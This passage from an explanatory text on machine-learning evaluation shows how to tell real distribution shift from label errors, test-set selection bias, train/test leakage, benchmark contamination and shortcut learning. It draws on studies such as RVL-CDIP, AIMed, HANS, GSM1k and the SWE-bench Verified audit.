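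The missing definitions had also affected research on out-of-distribution data. In 2023, Gu and colleagues used receipts as documents outside RVL-CDIP's categories, and in 2025 Sheikh and colleagues used business cards. But Larson and Leach found that RVL-CDIP's budget category includes receipts and its resume category includes a few business cards. They point out that the earlier researchers could not have known this without published definitions.

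The study needed documents that fit none of the 16 labels. The receipts were out-of-distribution by origin, since they came from another source, but "budget" was a correct label for them. A classifier that confidently chose that label would have been counted as failing to recognize unfamiliar material.

Faulty labels also accounted for much of one performance drop. LayoutLMv3, a model that uses a page's text, layout and image, scored 94.8 percent on the RVL-CDIP test set and 83.7 percent on 1,002 documents from other sources, most of them newer. Larson and Leach retrained it after correcting the labels and removing pages without a single clear category. It then scored 97.5 percent on the corrected test set and 97.2 percent on the same 1,002 documents, shrinking the drop from 11.1 points to 0.3. Almost all the improvement on those documents came from handwritten pages. Models that used only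 the image still lost 9.0 to 19.7 points after the correction, so faulty labels did not fully explain their drops.

Faulty labels had also raised LayoutLMv3's original home score. On test pages whose label the audit changed, the model trained on the original data gave the old label 75.8 percent of the time. It had learned the annotators' mistakes, and the original test labels counted those answers as correct. Automatic searches for label errors can fail for the same reason. One common method uses a model trained on the same labels it is checking. It found at most 22.8 percent of the wrong labels in the test set, so people need to check at least a random sample.

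### Human scores on both sets

If people following the same instructions get 96 percent of the film reviews and 95 percent of the restaurant reviews right, difficulty explains little of the classifier's 12-point drop. If they get 96 and 85 percent right, restaurant reviews may simply be harder to judge. The classifier then lost only one point more than people did:

$$(92-80)-(96-85)=1$$

Researchers need human scores on both sets to distinguish these cases, as in the replication of SQuAD.

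The subtraction is only a rough guide. A long review may tire a human reader without being harder for a classifier, and wrong labels can lower human scores just as hard texts can. Human scores also have sampling error. If people judge only 200 restaurant reviews, their score of 85 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points.

A model that was never trained on the home dataset can also serve as a control, and it takes less work than collecting human scores. SigLIP 2, which matches images to descriptions, got 54.0 percent of the original RVL-CDIP test pages right but 93.1 percent of the new documents. The new documents were probably easier, partly because Larson and Leach had accepted only unambiguous examples, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the large drops of the image models. This control is weaker than a human score because SigLIP 2 may have been trained on more modern documents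 than old scans, which could also have raised its score on the new documents.

### A false drop from the selection of test items

Researchers sometimes try to make two test sets equally hard by choosing items with similar ratings. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed how this can go wrong with ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Other researchers had built a new ImageNet test set, matching the photographs by the share of annotators who accepted each label. Models still scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set.

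The same problem can arise with reviews. Suppose a team keeps only reviews on which three readers agree. Readers always agree on clear reviews, but on ambiguous ones each reader picks one of two labels at random, so all three agree a quarter of the time. If 10 percent of the film reviews and 50 percent of the restaurant reviews are ambiguous, about 3 percent of the selected film reviews and 20 percent of the selected restaurant reviews will be ambiguous. Readers agree perfectly on both selected sets, but a classifier that gets 95 percent of clear reviews and half of the ambiguous ones right will score about 94 percent on the film reviews and 86 percent on the restaurant reviews.

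Asking three new readers reveals the difference. They agree on about 98 percent of the selected film reviews but only 85 percent of the restaurant reviews. Engstrom and colleagues ran a similar check on photographs, with 40 new annotators for each one. In the original ratings, average acceptance was 71 percent for the old photographs and 73 percent for the new ones. In the new ratings, it was 85.2 percent for the old photographs and 80.7 percent for the new ones, so the new photographs were harder. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

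### What to report beside a drop

Besides describing both populations and how annotators labeled them, a report of a performance drop should include:

- The number of items in each set and a confidence interval for the drop. With 5,000 film reviews and 1,000 restaurant reviews, a fall from 92 to 80 percent is a drop of 12 ± 2.6 points.
- The drop for every training run, or a statement that there was only one.
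- How often each label occurs in each set, and how the team merged any labels.
- The share of labels that changed when the same annotators relabeled a random sample from both sets.
- Human accuracy on both sets, with the number of people and items.
- New measurements of any rating the team used to select items.

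## Checking for overlap between training and test data

Leakage, where test items or near copies of them appear in the training data, can inflate a score even if the code, labels and sample size are all in order. A classifier that scores 92 percent on film reviews may have memorized some of the test reviews. If it would score only 80 percent on new film reviews, a score of 80 percent on restaurant reviews will wrongly look like a drop caused by the new kind of text.

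### How much of a drop leakage can explain

Let λ be the share of test items that have a copy in the training set, *a*<sub>copied</sub> the model's accuracy on those items and *a*<sub>new</sub> its accuracy on the rest. The home score is then

$$a_{\text{home}}=\lambda\,a_{\text{copied}}+(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{new}}$$

If 60 percent of the film reviews have copies, and the classifier gets all of those and 80 percent of the others right, it scores 92 percent. Leakage then explains the whole 12-point drop. If only 10 percent have copies, leakage explains very little of it. Out of every 100 reviews, even if the classifier got all 10 copied ones right, it must have got 82 of the other 90 right to score 92 percent. Its accuracy on reviews without copies was therefore about 91 percent, so the copies added less than one point. Counting the copies is often enough to rule out leakage as the main cause.

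This calculation assumes that a copy helps only with the test item it matches, which is doubtful for large language models. A copy can also lower the model's score if its label differs from the test item's, as happened with some of the repeated prompts in Aegis 2.0.

A team that finds many copies can drop the affected items from the test set and recompute the score, but the remaining items may be harder than average. It is safer to delete the copies from the training set, retrain, and use the full test set.

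### Measuring near copies

Exact copies are easy to find, but near copies require a measure of similarity. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, represent each text by a list *c* of how often each word occurs in it, leaving out very common words. They compare two texts by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the words occur in the same proportions and 0 if the texts share no words. For each test item *t<sub>i</sub>* they find the most similar training item *u*, then average over all *n* test items:

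$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{u\,\in\,\text{train}}\;\frac{c(t_i)\cdot c(u)}{\lVert c(t_i)\rVert\,\lVert c(u)\rVert}$$

"Great film, great cast" and "great film, weak plot" have a similarity of 0.61 when *c* counts single words. The similarity falls to 0.33 when *c* counts pairs of neighboring words, and to zero when it counts runs of three words (trigrams). Overlap in trigrams is therefore a much stronger sign of copying than overlap in single words.

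The clearest result comes from AIMed, a dataset for finding related proteins in biomedical texts. AIMed has no official test set, so researchers had split it into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. A sentence that names three proteins yields three items, one for each pair, and a random split spreads these items across training and test data. Elangovan and colleagues compared this split with one that keeps all items from the same document together. They report F1, which combines the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of true relations that the model finds.

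| | Random split | Split by document |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in single words (percent) | 97.0 | 67.1 |
| Overlap in trigrams (percent) | 73.2 | 20.8 |
| F1 of BioBERT | 77.9 | 64.4 |
| F1 of BiLSTM | 71.7 | 58.7 |
| F1 of ConvRes | 69.9 | 56.1 |

All three models lost 13 to 14 points, although the texts, the labels and the models' designs were the same under both splits. A team that had published BioBERT's score of 77.9 and then tested the model on further documents from the same collection would have seen a drop of about 13 points, and might have called the new documents out-of-distribution. The split also matters for comparing models, because BioBERT, the best of the three under either split, scored lower on unseen documents than the worst model did under the random split. The copied sentences may not account for the full loss, because splitting by document also removes other sentences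 on the same subject from the training data.

### Scores by similarity

Elangovan and colleagues also kept the official splits of four other datasets and checked whether BERT did better on test items that resemble the training data. They sorted the test items by similarity and divided them into quarters.

| Task and measure | Least similar quarter | Second | Third | Most similar quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
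| Chemical names in patents (ChEMU), F1 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| Gene names (BC2GM), F1 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 85.9 |
| Articles on protein interactions (BC3ACT), F1 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| Articles on protein interactions (BC3ACT), accuracy | 88.8 | 82.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| Film reviews (SST-2), accuracy | 92.8 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 92.9 |

The trend is clear for chemical and gene names but nearly absent for SST-2. SST-2 accuracy seems to climb from 85.0 to 96.8 percent when sentences are grouped into fixed bands of similarity instead of quarters, but the lowest band holds only 1.1 percent of the sentences and the highest holds 3.5 percent. A team that reports results by band should therefore state how many items each band contains.

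SST-2 also shows that the measure can miss differences in meaning. It gives "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" a similarity of 100 percent because it ignores common words, including "not". A classifier that remembered the first example would probably get the second wrong.

On BC3ACT, accuracy falls as similarity rises. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that the mix of labels explains this. Half of the training articles are about protein interactions, but only about 15 percent of the test articles are, and those test articles tend to be slightly more similar to the training data. Confounding can also make accuracy rise with similarity, since items that resemble the training data may simply be easier. Scores by similarity can therefore give reason to suspect leakage, but comparing two splits on AIMed provides much better evidence.

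### Questions that appear in both sets

Word counts can miss paraphrases, so *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) used human annotators to look for repeated questions in three popular datasets of factual questions. Each dataset had been split at random and had no exact duplicates. For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers. Between 28 and 34 percent of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set. Most differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Between 58 and 72 percent of the test answers also appeared as answers in the training set.

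The researchers then scored existing models separately on repeated questions, new questions with familiar answers, and new questions with new answers. The figures below are the percentages of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
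| FID, which looks up documents | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| BART, which answers from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART did no better overall than a program that finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer. Its score would collapse on new questions, even ones similar in style, and calling those questions out-of-distribution would hide the reason. FID, a less extreme case, also does much better on repeated questions, but Lewis and colleagues expect common answers such as countries and public figures to be rarer among the new answers. Part of FID's drop may therefore reflect harder questions.

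### Where fair testing lies

If test items very similar to the training data count as leaked and very different ones count as out-of-distribution, a fair test seems to need items somewhere in between, and nobody has defined that range. Elangovan and colleagues say the acceptable level of similarity depends heavily on the data and the task, and is naturally higher when the training data are plentiful and varied.

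No single similarity threshold can work, because a similarity score doesn't show why two texts are alike. Different reviewers may independently write "great film, great cast", and future reviewers will too, so removing such reviews would make the test harder than the classifier's real work. But two items cut from the same sentence are alike for a reason that won't recur when the model reads new documents.

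The better standard is how closely the texts the model will be used on resemble the training data. A fair test set resembles the training data to the same degree. Suppose the average film review posted after training has a similarity of 0.60 to its nearest training review. A test set that averages 0.60 is fair, one that averages 0.85 probably contains leaked items, and one that averages 0.40 is stricter than the intended use requires. Applying this standard, like claiming distribution shift, requires stating which population the score is meant to describe.

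It also shows how to split the data. Whatever will be new when people use the model should be new in the test set.

| Split by | What stays together | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Document | All items from one text | Accuracy on new texts |
| Author | Everything one person wrote | Accuracy on new writers |
| Template | All questions built on one pattern | Accuracy on new kinds of question |
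| Date | Everything written before a cutoff | Accuracy on later texts |

Splitting by author matters if, for instance, one critic dislikes nearly every film and ends each review with the same phrase. With a random split, the classifier can learn the phrase from some of the critic's reviews and use it to classify others in the test set. But if the site's regular critics will also write most of its future reviews, a random split is the more realistic test. As an example of splitting by template, Elangovan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Min, which sorted questions about medical records into groups of paraphrases and kept each group on one side of the split. Models did significantly worse on the stricter test sets.

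Splitting by date keeps later texts out of the training data, but those texts may also differ in subject and vocabulary, so the split can replace leakage with a real shift. A team can separate the two by also holding out some whole documents from the training period. If the model scores higher on a random split than on these documents, that suggests overlap. If its score falls further on the later documents, that suggests a change over time or one of the other faults.

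### Contamination in open training data

Developers of large language models can't rely on a train/test split, because they train on much of the public web, where most benchmarks are available. Many therefore search the training data for runs of text that match test items and delete what they find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, examined how much this search misses in the training data of Olmo 3, which are public. They converted texts to numerical representations of their meaning, retrieved the closest matches to each test item, and had a language model judge whether each match posed the same problem as the item.

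They found at least one such "semantic duplicate" for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. None of the standard filters they reproduced would have removed more than 6.5 percent of the matching pairs. They also found at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, word for word in one of Olmo 3's training datasets. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

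Verbatim copies of test items are clearly leakage, but some semantic duplicates are debatable because the definition includes training problems that are more general than the test item or that supply its key idea. In one matching pair, the task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a standard beginner exercise that a programmer could have practiced elsewhere without cheating.

The training experiments are better evidence that duplicates inflate scores. Spiesberger and colleagues further trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy rose from 66 to about 86 percent, and it rose just as much on the problems they had not rewritten. The score on a set of detective puzzles stayed about the same, though the model scored close to chance on those. Training on texts close to MuSR in meaning but not duplicates of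 it hardly changed the MuSR score.

The effect differs between benchmarks. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles gave almost no benefit, and one kind of rewriting lowered accuracy. Training on rewritten MBPP problems raised accuracy on held-out MBPP problems by 7 points. It also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55 to 67 percent, so the model seems to have learned to program better rather than memorized a test.

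In another experiment, the researchers mixed duplicates into ordinary training data at the rate they had estimated for MBPP, four for each test item per 10,000 examples. In all three models, accuracy on the half of MuSR without duplicates was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse, falling from 57 to 51 percent between the fifth and tenth passes through the data. Still, since training on duplicates improved accuracy on other problems in the benchmark, deleting the leaked items from a test set may leave the score inflated. Some of the gain may come from practice with the benchmark's format, which would also be of little use on other tasks.

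### When the training data are secret

Researchers who don't have a model's training data must infer from the model's behavior whether that data included a particular text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods that do this using the probabilities a model assigns to words. Most of the tests used models whose training data was known. The methods were right in 201 of 335 tests (60 percent), while random guessing would be right about half the time.

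Each method failed in its own way:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares a suspect dataset with one the model has certainly not seen, and tests whether the suspect texts look more familiar. It worked well when the two sets were alike. But it wrongly reported that OLMo 2 had trained on the training splits of MMLU and DROP, two public benchmarks, possibly because those splits differ from the test splits in style or difficulty.
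- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates artificial texts to serve as the unseen set. A benchmark is too small to train a good generator, so the artificial texts were easy to tell from real ones whether or not the model had seen the latter.
- CoDeC places another item from the same dataset before each text and measures how often this makes the model less confident, on the theory that examples help little with data the model already knows. It gave similar scores to training and test splits of the same dataset, so it can indicate that a model knows this kind of text but not that it saw these items.

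LLM Dataset Inference gives false alarms because a distribution shift can look like leakage, just as leakage can look like a shift. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data remain the most reliable basis for claims about contamination.

Many commercial models don't reveal probabilities, only the text they produce. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the idea behind CoDeC to this situation. They ask a model to predict selected words of a text, with and without extracts from similar texts in front, and count how often the extracts turn a wrong prediction into a right one ("helped") or the reverse ("hurt"). The score is the share of changes that hurt:

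$$S=\frac{\text{hurt}}{\text{hurt}+\text{helped}}$$

For a patent text that a small open model had seen in training, the extracts made 11 predictions worse and 2 better, a score of 0.85. For a 2025 patent that it had not seen, they made 1 prediction worse and 10 better, a score of 0.09. Across 11 open models, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUROC of 0.95. The unseen datasets were all newer than the training data, so changes in the texts over time may have contributed to this result. Lau and colleagues reply that a change of domain alone would not easily explain why otherwise helpful extracts make predictions worse.

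The method was not reliable on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text. The scores of two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6 did not clearly separate older benchmarks from datasets published in 2026. Very capable models predict most words correctly without help, which leaves few changes to count. Lau and colleagues add that such outside evidence can never prove that a developer trained on particular data. A negative result does not prove that the developer didn't train on it, either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, recommends reporting "no contamination detected" only as a finding specific to the method and level of access used.

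### Benchmarks withdrawn for contamination

A model's ability to reproduce a test item from memory is stronger evidence of overlap. Such evidence contributed to OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had published in 2024. The benchmark consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and hidden tests check each solution. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original programmers' fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number.

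Faulty tests made the leaked knowledge more useful. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious defects in 59 percent. Some tests required a function or parameter name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that had not seen the fix could write a correct solution and still fail these tests, but one trained on the project's later release notes could supply the expected name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning mentioned a parameter added in a later version of the software.

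Reciting a fix proves that a model saw that task during training, but it doesn't show how many points this added to the model's score. A model may also have learned from fixes it can't recite. The audit therefore gave good reason to distrust the benchmark, but it didn't provide a corrected score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination there. It later retracted the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. A model may score lower on Pro than on Verified because it has seen fewer of the answers, the tasks are longer or different tests are broken, so a lower score alone doesn't show that unfamiliar code caused the drop. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its leakage checks and a second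 score on any cleaner subset of its tasks.

### New and altered versions of old tests

Researchers can also measure score inflation without knowing a model's training data, by writing a new test that matches the old one. In the best-known example, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems like those in GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. The new set, GSM1k, matches GSM8k in the number of steps and the size of the answers. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22 percent of the time, barely better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was not harder for them.

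Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, especially in the Phi and Mistral families. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to the GSM8k test problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop, but they may still have seen GSM8k. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral kept only that model's data clean. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones.

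Leakage is only one possible cause of a gap between scores on the old and new tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GSM8k and their new set are very similar but not identically distributed, which could explain some of the gap. Developers may also have favored models that happened to do well on GSM8k, which would inflate the old score even if no test item leaked.

Altering existing problems takes less work than writing new ones. Researchers turn a problem into a template and fill in new names or numbers, as in GSM-Symbolic, a set of variations on GSM8k problems. A drop on the altered problems suggests that the model depends on the original wording or values, but larger numbers can also cause a drop by making the arithmetic harder. If scores don't drop, that is only weak evidence against leakage, because a model that has memorized the method for a problem can apply it to new numbers.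 Zhang and colleagues point out that such variations cover only a tiny part of the possible problems.

The team can easily build a new test for the film review classifier by collecting 1,000 recent reviews from the same site, using the original procedure, and checking that none has a copy in the training set. If the classifier scores about 80 percent on them, the switch to restaurant reviews did not cause the drop. If it scores about 92 percent, leakage did not inflate its score on the original film test. The classifier may still rely on the names of admired directors, though, since those names probably predict the verdict in the new film reviews too.

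## Checking whether the model relies on shortcuts

To find a shortcut, such as relying on the names of admired directors, a team has to look at items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### How a shortcut arises and why a random split hides it

Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on the training data. Any rule that predicts the labels reduces those errors, even if it has nothing to do with the task. Suppose fans on the film site write long reviews while disappointed viewers write a line or two, so that the rule "long reviews are favorable, short ones unfavorable" correctly labels 90 percent of reviews. A classifier that has learned this rule already makes few errors, so further training may not change it much.

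Let ρ be the share of items for which the shortcut gives the right answer, *a*<sub>works</sub> the model's accuracy on those items and *a*<sub>fails</sub> its accuracy on the rest. Its score is then

$$a=\rho\,a_{\text{works}}+(1-\rho)\,a_{\text{fails}}$$

If the classifier gets 98 percent of reviews right where the rule works and 38 percent where it fails, it scores 92 percent on the film site. Diners with a complaint may write at length too, so suppose the rule works for only 70 percent of restaurant reviews. The same classifier then scores 80 percent. (How to divide the blame between the classifier and the change in ρ is a separate question.)

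A random test set has the same ρ as the training data, apart from sampling error, so the score stays near 92 percent no matter how many film reviews the team collects. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes the missing counterexamples as "systematic gaps" in a dataset. For example, in both the training and test sets of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the second sentence almost never contains "sleeping", "tv" or "cat" when it follows from the first.

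A few counterexamples are usually not enough to prevent a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261, so a model that always answers "follows" is right on 89 percent of them. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation only in the first sentence, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

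### Early evidence from sentence pairs

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed how shortcuts get into a dataset. The makers of SNLI gave crowd workers a photo caption and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one definitely false. The workers seem to have used the same few tricks repeatedly. For a false sentence they often added "nobody" or "no", or said that the people were asleep. For a true one they replaced "dog" with "animal".

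A simple classifier given only the new sentence, without the caption, labeled 67 percent of the SNLI test items correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have been correct for 34 percent. On MNLI, the classifier labeled 52 to 54 percent correctly.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into "easy" ones, which this classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. This gap suggests that the model used the cues, but the hard items may also be more difficult in other ways or have more wrong labels. The score on the hard items is still about twice what guessing would give, so the model must have learned more than the cues.

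HANS, the challenge set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built, is a sharper test. The first sentence in every pair contains all the words of the second, but it implies the second in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". Four models trained on MNLI were almost always right when the first sentence implied the second. When it didn't, they scored below 10 percent in most cases, where guessing would give 50. The difficulty of the sentences can't explain this pattern. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored 75 percent when the first sentence implied the second and 77 percent when it didn't.

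Models trained on the same data can differ in how much they use a shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI. BERT scored about 52 percent on all of HANS, and RoBERTa scored about 74 percent. Finding a shortcut in a dataset is therefore a reason to test whether the model uses it, but doesn't show that it does.

### The protein case

Elangovan and colleagues looked for a shortcut that might explain a real performance drop. They used BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, to decide whether a research paper's abstract reports phosphorylation between two named proteins, in which one attaches a phosphate group to the other. On the test set, 62.5 percent of the relations it reported were right. Elangovan, Li and colleagues (2022) had earlier applied the system to 18 million abstracts in *Large-scale protein-protein post-translational modification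 extraction*. When people checked 30 of its confident phosphorylation predictions from those abstracts, only 6 (20 percent) were right.

The researchers read BioBERT's predictions and identified a few surface features that might explain them. These are the share of the abstract taken up by each protein's name, the length of the shortest passage containing both names and a trigger word such as "phosphorylates", and the share of sentences that name both proteins. A program can compute all three without determining which protein acts on which.

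The researchers then built two surrogate models, simple programs designed to reproduce BioBERT's answers. One used only the most common words in each class. The other added the surface features and a decision tree, which reaches each answer through at most four yes-or-no questions. They argue that if a surrogate can closely imitate BioBERT, there is no evidence that BioBERT has learned more than the surrogate.

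They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of matching answers and *p<sub>e</sub>* the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The correction matters here because only 44 of the 352 test items are true cases of phosphorylation. A program that always outputs "no" matches 87.5 percent of the labels, but its kappa is zero.

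| What the surrogate imitates | Proteins, words only | Proteins, with surface features | ChemProt, with surface features | SNLI, with surface features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, training set | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| True labels, test set | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Model's answers, test set | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Model's answers, new abstracts | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.44 | not tested |

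On the protein test set, the surrogate with surface features agreed more with BioBERT's predictions (0.73) than with the true labels (0.55). Elangovan and colleagues take this as a sign that BioBERT relies on those features more than the task justifies. They found no such pattern on ChemProt, a dataset of relations between chemicals and proteins, or on SNLI, where they used features such as sentence length and negation. The models could still rely on other shortcuts on those datasets, because a simple surrogate can only detect shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

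### How much the agreement proves

A surrogate's agreement with a model is weak evidence that the model relies on surface features, because those features also go with the right answer. When two protein names appear near "phosphorylates", the abstract often does report phosphorylation, so a model that understood the sentence would often agree with the surrogate. The rise from 0.55 to 0.73 is harder to explain this way, but wrong labels could have contributed to it. The researchers took the labels from a database that doesn't record every relation in an abstract. When they checked the most confident test predictions by hand, three that had been counted as errors were right. Such labeling errors lower a surrogate's agreement with the labels but not with BioBERT.

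The higher agreement on new abstracts, 0.85, probably comes from how that set was selected, and it doesn't show that BioBERT relied more on the distance between proteins when the text was new. The researchers drew the set from the most confident quarter of BioBERT's predictions, with 250 positive and 5,000 negative ones, which left out the doubtful cases that are probably hardest to imitate. Agreement also rose from 0.25 to 0.77 for the surrogate that used only words, which had no information about the distance between proteins. Adding the surface features increased agreement by 0.48 on the test set but only 0.08 on the new abstracts.

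The model's errors are better evidence. Of the 24 wrong predictions in the human check, 19 came from abstracts that did not describe the predicted relation. For example, one abstract reports that mutations of the gene FLT3 cause phosphorylation of its products, and also mentions the protein IL3. The model predicted phosphorylation between IL3 and FLT3. Elangovan and colleagues (2022) conclude that the model found relevant abstracts but often matched the wrong proteins. We would expect this from a rule based on proximity. Another three errors came from the program that identifies protein names, not from the model.

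The new abstracts that received confident predictions were also about as similar in wording to the training abstracts as the test abstracts were. Unfamiliar vocabulary is therefore an unconvincing explanation for the drop, but another kind of distribution shift could still have caused it.

### Could class frequency explain the drop?

Precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, depends on how common true cases are. Let π be the share of protein pairs that are true cases, *r* the share of true cases the model finds and *f* the share of other pairs it wrongly reports. Then

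$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The published counts are enough to work out both rates. BioBERT reported 24 relations on the test set, and a precision of 62.5 percent means that 15 were right and 9 were wrong. It therefore found 15 of the 44 true cases (*r* = 34 percent) and wrongly reported 9 of the 308 others (*f* = 2.9 percent). Keeping these rates fixed and changing only the frequency of true cases gives the following precision:

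| True cases among all pairs | Precision |
|---|---|
| 12.5 percent (the test set) | 62.5 percent |
| 5 percent | 38 percent |
| 2 percent | 19 percent |
| 1 percent | 11 percent |

If true cases make up about 2 percent of pairs in the new abstracts, precision falls to about 20 percent even if BioBERT's error rates on true and false cases are the same as in the test abstracts. This figure is calculated from the published counts, and neither paper reports it.

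The 2022 paper doesn't report how common true cases are among the 18 million abstracts, but they are probably rarer than in the test set. All the test abstracts came from a database of known protein interactions, and even the negative examples were other pairs of proteins in those abstracts. The large search covered every pair of proteins that the system recognized in any abstract. However, many of the 18 million abstracts never mention phosphorylation, which may make false reports rarer too.

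The 62.5 and 20 percent figures also cover different kinds of predictions. The 30 checked predictions behind the 20 percent figure had passed a strict filter, which required high average confidence and little disagreement among ten copies of the model, but the 62.5 percent figure includes predictions that would have failed it. Nine test predictions passed the filter, and all nine were correct when checked by hand. The fair comparison is therefore 9 of 9 against 6 of 30, which is an even larger drop.

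Class frequency could still explain this larger drop, because the test set is too small to show how often the filter lets errors through. No errors appeared among about 300 negative pairs, but the false-report rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, precision would fall to 20 percent if about 1.3 percent of pairs were true cases.

A change in how often true cases occur is a label shift if the texts within each class stay alike. In that case, the protein example would support the kind of explanation that Elangovan and colleagues use it to question. They could check this by labeling a random sample of the new pairs, including pairs for which BioBERT reported no relation. If BioBERT still finds about a third of true cases and wrongly reports about 3 percent of the others, it distinguishes true cases from false ones as well in the new abstracts as in the old. If the false-report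 rate has risen sharply, the change in frequency does not fully explain the drop. To test whether BioBERT relies on the distance between the proteins, they would still need to change that distance without changing the meaning.

### Subsets and edited texts

The quickest direct test is to divide an existing test set into items where the suspected shortcut gives the right answer and items where it doesn't, then compare the model's scores on each. If the film classifier scores 98 percent on long favorable and short unfavorable reviews but 38 percent on the others, there is good reason to suspect it relies on length. But the others may be harder for a different reason, such as more irony in short favorable reviews.

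Editing the text avoids much of this problem, because each edited item is compared with its original. A team can replace an admired director's name with an unknown director's and leave the rest of the review unchanged. The correct answer stays the same, so if the classifier's answer changes, the name influenced it.

Ravuru and Srivastava automated this test. A language model proposed patterns that might predict the labels and wrote each one as a short piece of code. The researchers kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then rewrote texts to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the rewrites. Finally, the researchers measured how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern fell.

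BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in MNLI, and RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on a pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when it was present. In film reviews, none of the 13 patterns that could be tested significantly affected BERT, probably because the patterns were words of praise and complaint. If a rewriter replaces "wonderful" with other praise, a classifier that relies on the review's meaning should still label it favorable.

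People checked 100 of the edits and found that six did not preserve the right label. An edit may also change more than the intended pattern, and GPT-4o removed patterns together when several occurred in the same text. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit for any one pattern.

### Contrast sets and matched pairs

A team can also change the meaning of test items while leaving possible shortcuts in place. Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits to test items, usually changing the correct label, and called the results contrast sets. In one film review, "The premise is promising" became "The premise is perfect", and a failure to connect with the audience became "a deep connection". A classifier that relies on the film's title or the length of the review will give both versions the same label, so it must get one of them wrong.

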